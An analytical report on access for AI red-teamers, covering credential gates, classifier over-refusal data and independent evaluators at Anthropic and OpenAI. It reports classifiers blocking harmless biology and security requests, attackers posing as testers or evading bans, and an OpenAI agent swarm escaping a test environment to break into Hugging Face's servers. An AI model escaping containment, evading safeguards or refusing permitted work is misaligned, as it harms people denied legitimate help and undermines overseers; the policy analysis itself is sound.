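Some simple arithmetic shows why a team of excellent testers can still miss a failure. Suppose that each tester has a chance *p* of finding it. The chance that one tester misses it is 1 − *p*, and if the testers work independently, the chance that all *n* of them miss it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one finds it is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose a model has two failures. Failure A is a way past its biology safeguards, and failure B is harmful advice to teenagers who have stopped eating. In this example, which uses invented numbers, each biology expert has a 10% chance of finding A and a 0.2% chance of finding B. Each clinician has a 1% chance of finding A and a 10% chance of finding B.

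| Team | Chance of finding A | Chance of finding B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 biology experts | 88% | 4% |
| 15 biology experts and 5 clinicians | 80% | 43% |
| 20 biology experts and 5 clinicians | 88% | 43% |

Replacing five biology experts with clinicians makes the team about ten times as likely to find B, but somewhat less likely to find A. A team of only biology experts would need about 280 people to have the same 43% chance of finding B.

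The swap raises the chance of finding B by about 39 percentage points and lowers the chance of finding A by about 7. The developer should therefore keep its experts if missing A would be more than about five times as bad as missing B, which is easy to believe when A could help someone start an epidemic. In that case, it would be better to add the clinicians without removing anyone, although the developer would have to pay five more salaries and give five more people access.

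The formula also assumes that testers find or miss a failure independently of one another, but experts often share training, tools and habits. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the experts' training never taught them to look for failures like A, so that none of them can find it. Otherwise, each has a 20% chance of finding it. Each expert still has a 10% chance overall, but the team of 20 now finds A only 49% of the time instead of 88%. Hiring more experts with the same training could never raise this above 50%.

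Permission rules affect both the number of testers, *n*, and each tester's chance of finding a failure, *p*. Strict vetting reduces *n*. Banning accounts after the first few suspicious messages reduces *p* for the remaining testers, especially for failures that appear only after many attempts. Extra information raises *p*, which is why a small team with deep access might find more failures than a large group without it. Nobody has good enough estimates of the real chances to calculate which effect is larger.

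### How to compare credentialed and open testing

No published trial appears to have had credentialed testers and open volunteers attack the same model under the same conditions. Past exercises are a poor substitute. Anthropic's public jailbreak contest, private bounties and work with governments differed in the safeguards tested, rewards, time allowed and information given to testers. Developers' reports often don't describe these conditions. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues note in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) that summaries of red teaming almost never include the protocol.

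A fair trial would use one version of a model and its safeguards, which the developer would agree not to change until the trial ended. The organisers would recruit one group of people who meet an existing scheme's requirements and another group open to any adult. Both groups would get the same hours, pay and protection from bans.

The organisers couldn't assign credentials at random, but within each group they could randomly decide who receives extra information and who receives narrow or open instructions. The eight resulting combinations would let them estimate the effects of information and instructions separately. The comparison between people with and without credentials would be less certain, because the two groups may also differ in motivation or experience.

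Before the trial, the organisers could plant some failures in the model so they would know which ones each group missed. Afterwards, judges who didn't know who had sent each report would try to reproduce the failures, remove duplicates and rate the severity of each. The judges should include both technical experts and people affected by the harms, given what Weidinger and colleagues found about recognising hate speech. For the most dangerous subjects, harmless substitutes could replace real weapons information.

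The trial would need many testers. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an exercise in which a single team tested ten specially trained models, and acknowledges that having only one team made it hard to judge how well each method worked. It also warns that a method's success after the organisers have revealed the answers is not strong evidence that it would have worked beforehand.

The most useful result would be the number of serious failures that only one group found. If the open group mostly repeated what the credentialed testers had reported, a developer would lose little by keeping strict entry requirements. If the open group found serious failures that the credentialed testers had missed, keeping those requirements would leave users exposed to such failures.

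## Do the gates prevent enough misuse to justify the research they block?

A light check on who may use a model for a few very dangerous subjects probably prevents enough misuse to justify the research it blocks. A strict check is much harder to justify, because it may deny access to thousands of honest people for each extra attacker it stops. Outsiders can't estimate this tradeoff more exactly, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to publish how many applicants it refuses or how many of them it believes were malicious.

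### The case for gates

Medical research can closely resemble work on a poison. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating parts of a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash. In computer security, defenders' work can likewise resemble attackers' work.

A stated purpose does little to separate legitimate testers from attackers. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a group posing as a legitimate security firm doing defensive tests used Claude against about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic judged the group to be Chinese state-sponsored. The group made its claim to the model, which could not check it. A gate requires evidence that a reviewer can confirm, such as a business registration.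 An intelligence service could probably supply that too, so the case doesn't prove that a gate would have stopped this group.

Applicants can also be sincere and wrong about their own work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed that their work was basic or defensive. The report also describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for biology that could support weapons development. They had got around Anthropic's ban on users in their countries, and some had obscured what they were studying. Anthropic doesn't assert that any of them intended harm. It concluded that a classifier can't reliably detect intent in such technical work, and that trusted-user programmes are therefore "the only safe way to serve frontier biological capabilities".

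A developer could also do far more harm by wrongly admitting an attacker than by wrongly refusing a biologist, because the attacker could start an epidemic, whereas the biologist may lose weeks of work. Anthropic's tests indicated that Fable 5 could give an attacker substantial help unavailable elsewhere.

Some evidence suggests that strong safeguards keep attackers away from the best models. In Anthropic's report on misuse it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, every case except one attempt to copy a model involved models less capable than Fable or Mythos. A researcher planning risky experiments on bird flu used only two of Anthropic's weakest models, because classifiers blocked the work on the stronger ones. But the public had access to Fable 5 for only the last part of that period, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it notices.

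### The safety margin

A classifier that separates safe requests from harmful ones will sometimes misjudge a request. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it calls this band of requests the safety margin. A wider margin lets fewer harmful requests through, because a request has to look more clearly safe to get an answer.

The margin also limits the harm from weak jailbreaks. Someone who slightly fools the classifier may get answers only to requests inside the margin, which are unlikely to be dangerous. Anthropic said every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June, including Amazon's, was of this kind.

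Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. After the model returned in July, Anthropic described how it intended the classifiers to treat cyber requests.

| Kind of request | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all of them |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration tests, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
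| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as part of the margin |
| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates | Allow, though the margin will catch some |

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost every biology question blocked and sent to a less capable model instead. It said the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months while it improved the classifier. In August, an update cut these diversions by about 85% in the company's tests, mostly by letting through everyday questions about health and schoolwork. Professional biology stayed blocked, but Anthropic has since introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program with looser safeguards for that work.

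The diversions also hinder people who measure what a model does. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that two companies had this problem when testing Fable 5. An older model answered about 8% of the tasks that Artificial Analysis set. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included the older model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. The university group could face the same choice about scoring if its questions about starvation set off a biology classifier, because it would then be grading a different model's advice.

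### How often do honest people get blocked?

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes a small outside test of Fable 5 from before the August update. The tester gave the model 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic benchmark, 15 in each of eight subjects. The classifier blocked 43 of them, including all 15 in high-school biology, one of which was about natural selection in giraffes. It blocked only 11 of the 15 in virology, the more dangerous subject, and none in computer security, mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. An older Claude model answered all 120. Fifteen questions per subject is too few for a precise rate, but the result shows that a wide margin can block a lot of harmless material.

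For a larger study, *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 requests from a US student competition in which teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Three models refused 12.2% of the requests overall and 43.8% of those about system hardening, which means closing off weaknesses before an attacker can use them. These rates are a poor guide to how often current models refuse, because the models date from 2024 and the count includes vague answers as well as outright refusals.

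In the same study, the models refused 21.8% of requests in which the students said they had authority to do the work, compared with 11.6% of the others. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks. That would be reasonable, since attackers often claim to have permission, but it means honest testers can't establish permission by explaining themselves. Linking verification to a tester's account solves this problem, which gives testers a good reason to favor gates.

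First-hand accounts suggest that researchers can get approval quickly. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in April that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had begun blocking exploit development that it had allowed days earlier. Once a conversation had triggered the safeguards, even a simple follow-up could fail, and researchers had to start again. A researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) was blocked in the morning and had Anthropic's approval that afternoon.

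In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026), the red teamer Helton describes waiting a few days for approval after Claude Code blocked a question about configuration options. Helton thought the check "wasn't exactly robust" and, once approved, found that Claude would write ransomware, which the approval did not cover. This was before Anthropic introduced its three tiers, so the checks may now be better. Still, a gate has little benefit if it delays an honest user and then fails to enforce its own limits.

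All these people worked in security and knew how to apply, and the two who described the process were accepted. Their experience is weak evidence about applicants who failed or gave up. In October Anthropic aimed to send a decision or a request for more information within seven business days, but that target doesn't show how long applicants waited.

### Who is left out, and why

Checks that rely on institutions most disadvantage researchers without an employer, who may be just as careful as university staff but have nobody to confirm it. Carter and Butchello warned that such checks also disadvantage newer and poorer organisations.

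Country-based rules exclude people because of what their governments might do with the access. Anthropic's September report gives some idea of whom these rules affect. The company examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had worrying uses. A ban by country therefore covers many harmless projects for each dangerous one, and in this case it had not kept the researchers out.

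Some exclusions are unrelated to trust. In October, Anthropic could not offer its cyber programme to most customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service, because Bedrock did not yet support human review of automated warnings. Companies that wanted to build a security product on Claude for their own customers could only register their interest.

A company that controls a gate can choose its critics. In Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, said that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. OpenAI nevertheless began by giving its more permissive model only to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. Favouritism in that choice would mostly harm competition between security firms, but it would be more serious if applicants wanted to test OpenAI's own safeguards, because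 the company could refuse the people most likely to embarrass it. A refused applicant who gets no detailed reason can't tell whether this has happened.

### A worked example

Suppose 10,000 people apply for access and 20 of them are malicious. A lenient gate admits 90% of honest applicants and 10% of malicious ones. A strict gate admits 50% of honest applicants and 5% of malicious ones. All these numbers are invented.

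| | No gate | Lenient gate | Strict gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest people admitted | 9,980 | 8,982 | 4,990 |
| Honest people refused | 0 | 998 | 4,990 |
| Attackers admitted | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| Attackers stopped | 0 | 18 | 19 |

The lenient gate refuses 998 honest people to stop 18 attackers, or about 55 for each attacker. The strict gate refuses another 3,992 honest people to stop one more attacker.

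Let *H* be the average harm an admitted attacker would do, allowing for the chance that the attack fails. Let *R* be the average value of the research lost per honest person refused. The lenient gate is better than no gate only if 18*H* is greater than 998*R*, which means *H* must be more than about 55 times *R*. The strict gate is better than the lenient one only if *H* is more than 3,992 times *R*.

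A developer could make the strict gate look better by comparing it with no gate. By that comparison, it stops 19 attackers and blocks 4,990 honest people, so it is justified if *H* is more than about 263 times *R*. But if *H* is 1,000 times *R*, the lenient gate is better than both the strict gate and no gate.

If each refusal costs $2,000 in lost research, the lenient gate is worthwhile when the average attacker would do more than about $111,000 of harm, and the strict gate's extra refusals are worthwhile when that harm is above about $8 million. Fraudsters who would each steal $300,000 therefore justify the lenient gate but not the strict one. Attackers who each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting an epidemic that costs $100 billion would do $100 million of harm on average, which justifies both.

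These answers depend heavily on the assumptions. If only 2 of the 10,000 applicants were malicious, the harm needed to justify either gate would be about ten times as great. If the honest applicants were developing vaccines, a refusal might cost far more than $2,000. The example also leaves out attackers who never apply because they expect to fail, and honest people who never apply because the form asks for an employer.

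### If refused attackers go elsewhere

A gate prevents harm only if the people it refuses can't do the same damage another way, and many can. Anthropic's September report describes criminals who used API keys stolen from the company's customers, and resellers who sold access in countries the company does not serve. When Claude refused a question, one platform for researchers sent it to a competitor's more permissive model. The platform's operator regained access within days of a ban. Another user Anthropic caught was already running a separate model on a private network, where no AI company could cut off access.

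If some of the refused attackers do just as much harm by other means, the average attacker must be more dangerous for the gates to be justified. The figures below again assume that refusing an honest applicant costs $2,000.

| Refused attackers with an equal substitute | Harm per attacker that justifies the lenient gate | Harm per attacker that justifies the strict gate over the lenient one |
|---|---|---|
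| None | $111,000 | $8 million |
| Half | $222,000 | $16 million |
| 80% | $554,000 | $40 million |
| All | No amount | No amount |

If 80% of the fraudsters who would each steal $300,000 have a substitute, the risk of fraud no longer justifies even the lenient gate, but the risk of an epidemic still justifies both gates.

The quality of the substitutes depends on the subject. In June, according to DIGIT, security experts who opposed the government's order against Fable 5 wrote that Anthropic's most capable models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that many of the experts used other models, including open-source ones, for such work every day. That weakens the case for restricting routine security work. It matters less for advanced biology, if Anthropic is right that Fable 5 offers help unavailable elsewhere, though that advantage may not last. Once anyone can download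 a model that does the same work, the gate stops almost nobody but still inconveniences honest applicants, so developers should review their restrictions as other models improve.

Criminals have tried to get past the gates, which suggests that the substitutes are not always good enough. Anthropic reports that one group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed each time.

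Some honest applicants can switch to another model too. If Anthropic turns down the penetration-testing firm, the firm may be able to write its exploits with another company's model and lose little. But the unaffiliated researcher who wants to know whether Claude's safeguards hold can't find out by testing a different model, so a refusal hinders applicants most when they want to study the model itself.

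### Monitoring and narrower permission

Monitoring people after admission could achieve more than a stricter gate. In the worked example, the lenient gate admits two attackers. If monitoring caught one of them before they did any harm, the lenient gate and monitoring together would stop as many attackers as the strict gate while refusing 3,992 fewer honest people. Monitoring makes mistakes too, but wrongly suspending 1% of the honest users would affect about 90 people.

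*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposed a combination of this kind for cybersecurity. Developers would block risky requests for most users but allow them for authenticated researchers, who might have to accept more detailed logging. Anthropic and OpenAI have since built similar schemes. Carter and Butchello think that even simple monitoring, such as counting a user's queries, could reveal unusual behaviour, and they suggest extra checks on heavy users. These checks would inconvenience safety testers, who often need many attempts.

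Monitoring has two serious weaknesses. It needs records, and the platform that sent refused questions to a competitor had hidden its users' conversations behind a service that kept no records. Monitoring may also come too late in biology, where one complete answer could be enough for misuse.

Limiting the scope of access reduces what an impostor can gain. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of which biology questions models should refuse, recommends different rules for different content. Models would refuse questions in the most restricted category from everyone except researchers checking that developers had removed that material from the training data. Verified scientists with institutional oversight could get answers in a less restricted category, except about the most dangerous pathogens. Content outside these two categories would be open to everyone. Such schemes rarely make an exception for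 people checking a safeguard, and this one is welcome.

A developer could apply the same idea to safety testing by approving a project for one subject, one model and a fixed number of weeks. The university group could then prompt the model for harmful advice about eating disorders while its weapons safeguards stayed in place. A poisoner who stole the group's identity would gain almost nothing, so the developer would have little reason to demand strong credentials for such a project.

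### Appeals and sponsors

Appeals help honest people most when they allow new evidence. If a developer repeated the same unreliable check, attackers would get another chance too. An attacker with an independent 10% chance of passing each time would have a 19% chance of passing at least once in two attempts and a 52% chance in seven. Real attempts are not independent, because a forged document that fails once should fail again. Even so, a developer that allows repeated applications should keep a record of earlier ones. It should also tell applicants what was missing, so that honest ones can supply it. A vague explanation hinders impostors but may leave honest people guessing for months.

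A sponsor could supply evidence that an unaffiliated researcher lacks. Carter and Butchello would accept either institutional affiliation or membership of a relevant group as a sign of legitimacy. A professional association or a bug bounty platform could confirm a researcher's identity and record, and agree to answer the developer's questions if something went wrong. Sponsors would have a reason to choose carefully if they lost the right to recommend researchers after a bad recommendation.

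A good record still wouldn't prove that a researcher is honest. In Anthropic's September report, one attacker claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had broken into and extorted. A sponsor that looked only at payments would have mistaken the attacker for a successful researcher. Sponsorship therefore works best with a limited scope, so that one mistaken recommendation doesn't give access to every capability.

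### Secure test environments

For the most dangerous subjects, a developer could control where the test takes place. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) describes trusted research environments, in which approved users bring their code to protected data and can remove only results that have passed a risk check. The paper proposes them for training AI on biological data, but a similar arrangement could work for testing models. A researcher could run thousands of attacks on a model's biology safeguards, have approved experts grade the answers inside the environment, and take out only the success rate.

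RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, has examined secure access to closed frontier models for evaluation companies and independent researchers (RUSI, 2026). Such access would suit the unaffiliated researcher if a sponsor could vouch for them and the environment ran the same model version and safeguards as the public service. It would be excessive for the university group, because the group's transcripts contain little that a stranger could use to cause harm.

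Testing in a secure environment still requires trust. A tester can remember a dangerous answer, and whoever checks the results before release could hold back embarrassing ones along with harmful ones. Thieves also target these environments. Anthropic reports that criminals broke into one AI vendor's automated evaluation environment and took the vendor's API keys for several developers' models.

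## Who should choose the testers: companies, governments or independent bodies?

A developer shouldn't choose the people who inspect its confidential work. An independent body backed by law would choose better, but none exists for AI yet. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pick nearly all the outsiders who inspect their confidential work, and British and American government testers have access only by agreement with the companies. But for most subjects, nobody needs to choose who may test a public model from an ordinary account.

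### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators "employee-like access", and said Anthropic would start without waiting for the others. The next month Anthropic announced that six METR staff had this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave them equipment, desks and access to its internal tools. Anthropic also encouraged employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues.

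METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic gave up any right to veto them. The company can still require redactions in a few categories. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, lists customer data, legally privileged material and details of how the models are built as examples. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. According to Anthropic, its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

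Anthropic compared the METR team to the examiners regulators station in the largest banks. But a bank examiner works for an authority that can demand records and punish the bank, and the bank can't dismiss the examiner. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answered "No", partly because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had.

The most important result so far, which nobody could have worked out from an ordinary account, came from work that began in August, before Anthropic announced these terms. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews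 and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it.

For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much wider right than the one it announced in October. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Earlier in the year, METR had assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It said in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions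 noted in the report.

Anthropic has a serious reason for secrecy, since publishing a method that speeds up AI research could make AI more dangerous. But readers have to trust METR's reading of evidence they can't see. A committee of British MPs asked Anthropic for the full report in November. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused for the company but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), in a reply with the same title, then asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the material but does not stop the company showing it to a committee in confidence.

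METR has also publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An evaluator that depended on Anthropic for money might have kept quiet about the threshold. METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic let it run models for free, mostly to analyse data.

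The personal ties between METR's staff and the companies are harder to remove. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Curi reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) that a lead investigator of an incident at OpenAI is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said he joined after the investigation ended.

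Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it had to meet accountants' standards of independence. AI companies reply that the field is small and that people who have worked at frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models. Both points are fair. A rule against any friendship between testers and company staff would exclude many of the people who can interpret a training run, but METR could keep staff with close ties to a company from assessing it.

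### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. The programme OpenAI announced on 16 November gives its four assessors narrower tasks.

| Assessor | What it will examine | A limit on its work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their training or the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice | It can't freely question employees whom OpenAI has not approved in advance |
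| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards successful behaviour) | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | It can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |

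Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models and read their unedited reasoning. OpenAI must approve each person and may screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and desks. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, and Transluce will publish those requests and any refusals.

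OpenAI will see Transluce's report before release and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. If the two disagree, Transluce can go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted findings. Transluce can therefore bypass OpenAI's managers, but only by appealing to another body within the wider organisation.

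The restriction on internal models could hide serious failures. In July OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A model can therefore harm outsiders before its public release. If Transluce finds that an internal model deceives its testers, the board committee will learn of this, but Transluce can't tell Hugging Face or anyone else.

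Apollo Research's terms say it may not publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding makes the company look bad. It can also ask assessors to delay publication.

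In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), researchers said this fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed to be really allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx wanted more interviews because employees "help you find your blind spots".

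OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. In these replies, OpenAI defends the programme as a first step but doesn't show that it is what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

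Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of organisations but thought OpenAI appeared to be retreating from Altman's pledge. He considered Goodfire's part closer to contract work than an assessment, and cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down. Such work can greatly benefit a company, but the public should not count it as independent scrutiny.

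Within three weeks, Apollo Research and OpenAI were disputing the scope of the assessment. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo Research's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had reduced it to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Nightingale researchers warned that the limits could prevent Apollo Research from reaching a definitive finding, according to *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026). The public knows about the dispute because Apollo Research had insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work. Using that right can damage OpenAI's reputation, but it doesn't give Apollo Research access to other training runs.

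### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded assessors rely on employees to tell them where to look, so employees need to know what they may say. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang from its safety team. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently.

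OpenAI said the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. According to Forlini (2026), *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, the company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not give the specific reasons. It did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. In Chan (2026), *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

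The three gave a different account in a joint letter and in separate posts. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". By Wang's account, OpenAI accused her of getting into an executive's email, although it had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. All three denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the press.

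Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI may have evidence it can't publish for legal or privacy reasons, and the researchers are describing their own dismissals. Even if OpenAI acted properly, the episode could make assessments worse, because employees who don't know exactly which rule their colleagues broke may decide to tell METR as little as possible.

The letter also warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to end its work with METR or give outside auditors much less access. But OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November. With its list of approved employees, staff at least know when they may talk, which could protect them from a later accusation. But the list also lets the company decide who the assessors hear from, and it may leave out the people most worried about a model. A better rule would let any employee speak to an assessor in confidence about safety, and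 would specify the few subjects they must not discuss.

### What governments can demand

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute don't need a developer's money, and they can draw on government knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that few private evaluators have. They found several universal jailbreaks in Anthropic's safeguards. But neither has a general legal power to make a developer hand over a model. Anthropic calls its work with them voluntary and says it grew from consultations into regular testing at various stages of development. A developer that disliked the results could decline to renew the arrangement.

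A government can also change its institute's purpose. Seth and Sankarapu recount that Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in early 2025, and that the United States replaced its own safety institute with CAISI later that year. They see a general move away from checking for catastrophic risks before release, though they acknowledge that each change had its own cause. This matters to the university group that studies harmful advice, because an institute focused on security is unlikely to prioritize how a chatbot answers a teenager who has stopped eating.

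A government is not always a neutral judge of a company either. If US officials had chosen the people who assessed the Fable 5 jailbreak, Anthropic would have had good reason to doubt the result, given its earlier dispute with the government over military use of its models.

In the United States, the White House has so far preferred to let the industry regulate itself. "These people are not 12-year-olds," an official told Curi. Developers have signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, welcomed the companies' openness but told Curi that it depended only on "their goodwill", which he thought was not enough.

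The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). It would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. This is much closer to bank supervision than anything Anthropic or OpenAI has arranged, because a company could not choose its examiners or send them away.

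Congress has not passed the draft, and most of its measures would start only after 18 months. The government would have to use that time to hire people who can read training records and spot a misleading evaluation, which would be difficult because many of them already work for developers or for METR and similar groups. If it hired too few, its inspectors would have great power but a weak understanding of what they were inspecting.

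Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can already request access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, to evaluate it, and can appoint independent experts to do the work. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer that refuses. The Commission therefore doesn't have to employ all the experts it needs, and those it appoints would not need the developer's invitation.

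### What the EU promises evaluators

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) offers developers a voluntary way to show they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, and Meta refused. For the most capable models, signatories agree to appoint qualified outside evaluators to test for systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. They may skip this if the model is about as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they looked early for suitable evaluators but couldn't appoint any.

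After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, its reasoning where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Each signatory chooses the evaluators but must publish its selection criteria.

The Code contains a promise that looks very much like the safe harbour proposed in 2024. Signatories will not retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing what they find. In return, the evaluators must:

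- avoid deliberately disrupting the service
- leave confidential user data alone, and delete any they obtain
- not use their access in ways that seriously endanger the public
- not use their findings to threaten anyone
- follow the developer's published disclosure procedure

The developer can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases, such as when publishing would make the risk worse. This is much shorter than the 90 days that Longpre and colleagues expected testers to accept. "Technical" retaliation presumably includes closing an account, so the Code gives accepted evaluators the protection that was hardest to secure in the US proposals.

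But the promise covers only evaluators the developer has accepted. The unaffiliated researcher could apply and might meet the published criteria, since the Code does not require a university post. If the developer refused, the researcher would again be bound by the ordinary usage policy. The university group would also have to persuade the developer that harmful advice about eating is a systemic risk, although the Code concentrates on much larger disasters.

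### A regulator that chooses researchers

For social media, by contrast, the EU has regulators choose the researchers. Under Article 40 of its Digital Services Act, researchers who want internal data from a very large platform apply to a national regulator. If the regulator approves them, it orders the platform to provide the data. The platform can ask the regulator to change the request only if it doesn't have the data or if providing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets.

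Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, say who funds them and be able to protect the data. Their project must help people understand or reduce risks to society in the EU. Successful researchers must also publish their results free of charge, whereas the AI companies treat publication as something to negotiate.

Article 40 has a looser rule for data that is already public on the platform. Researchers still have to be independent and careful with data, but they don't have to belong to a research organisation or get a regulator's approval first. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the Act, partly because it had obstructed this kind of research. X's terms had banned eligible researchers from collecting public data automatically. Platforms therefore can't use their terms to justify blocking research that the law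 allows.

The same division would work well for AI. People would need a regulator's approval to see internal records or test unreleased models, but anyone who behaved responsibly could test the public version. The regulator could still require approval for tests involving biological weapons and a few similar subjects.

Article 40 is slow, though. The Act became law in 2022, but researchers could not apply for internal data until October 2025. A regulator has 80 working days to decide on an application. A frontier model could be out of date before a researcher is allowed to examine its records.

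### Independent auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private auditors, both commercial and nonprofit, check developers' safety claims using confidential information. The auditors would examine the whole company as well as its models, including how it protects its systems, uses AI internally and makes safety decisions. Some of the more than 40 contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would gain work from such a system.

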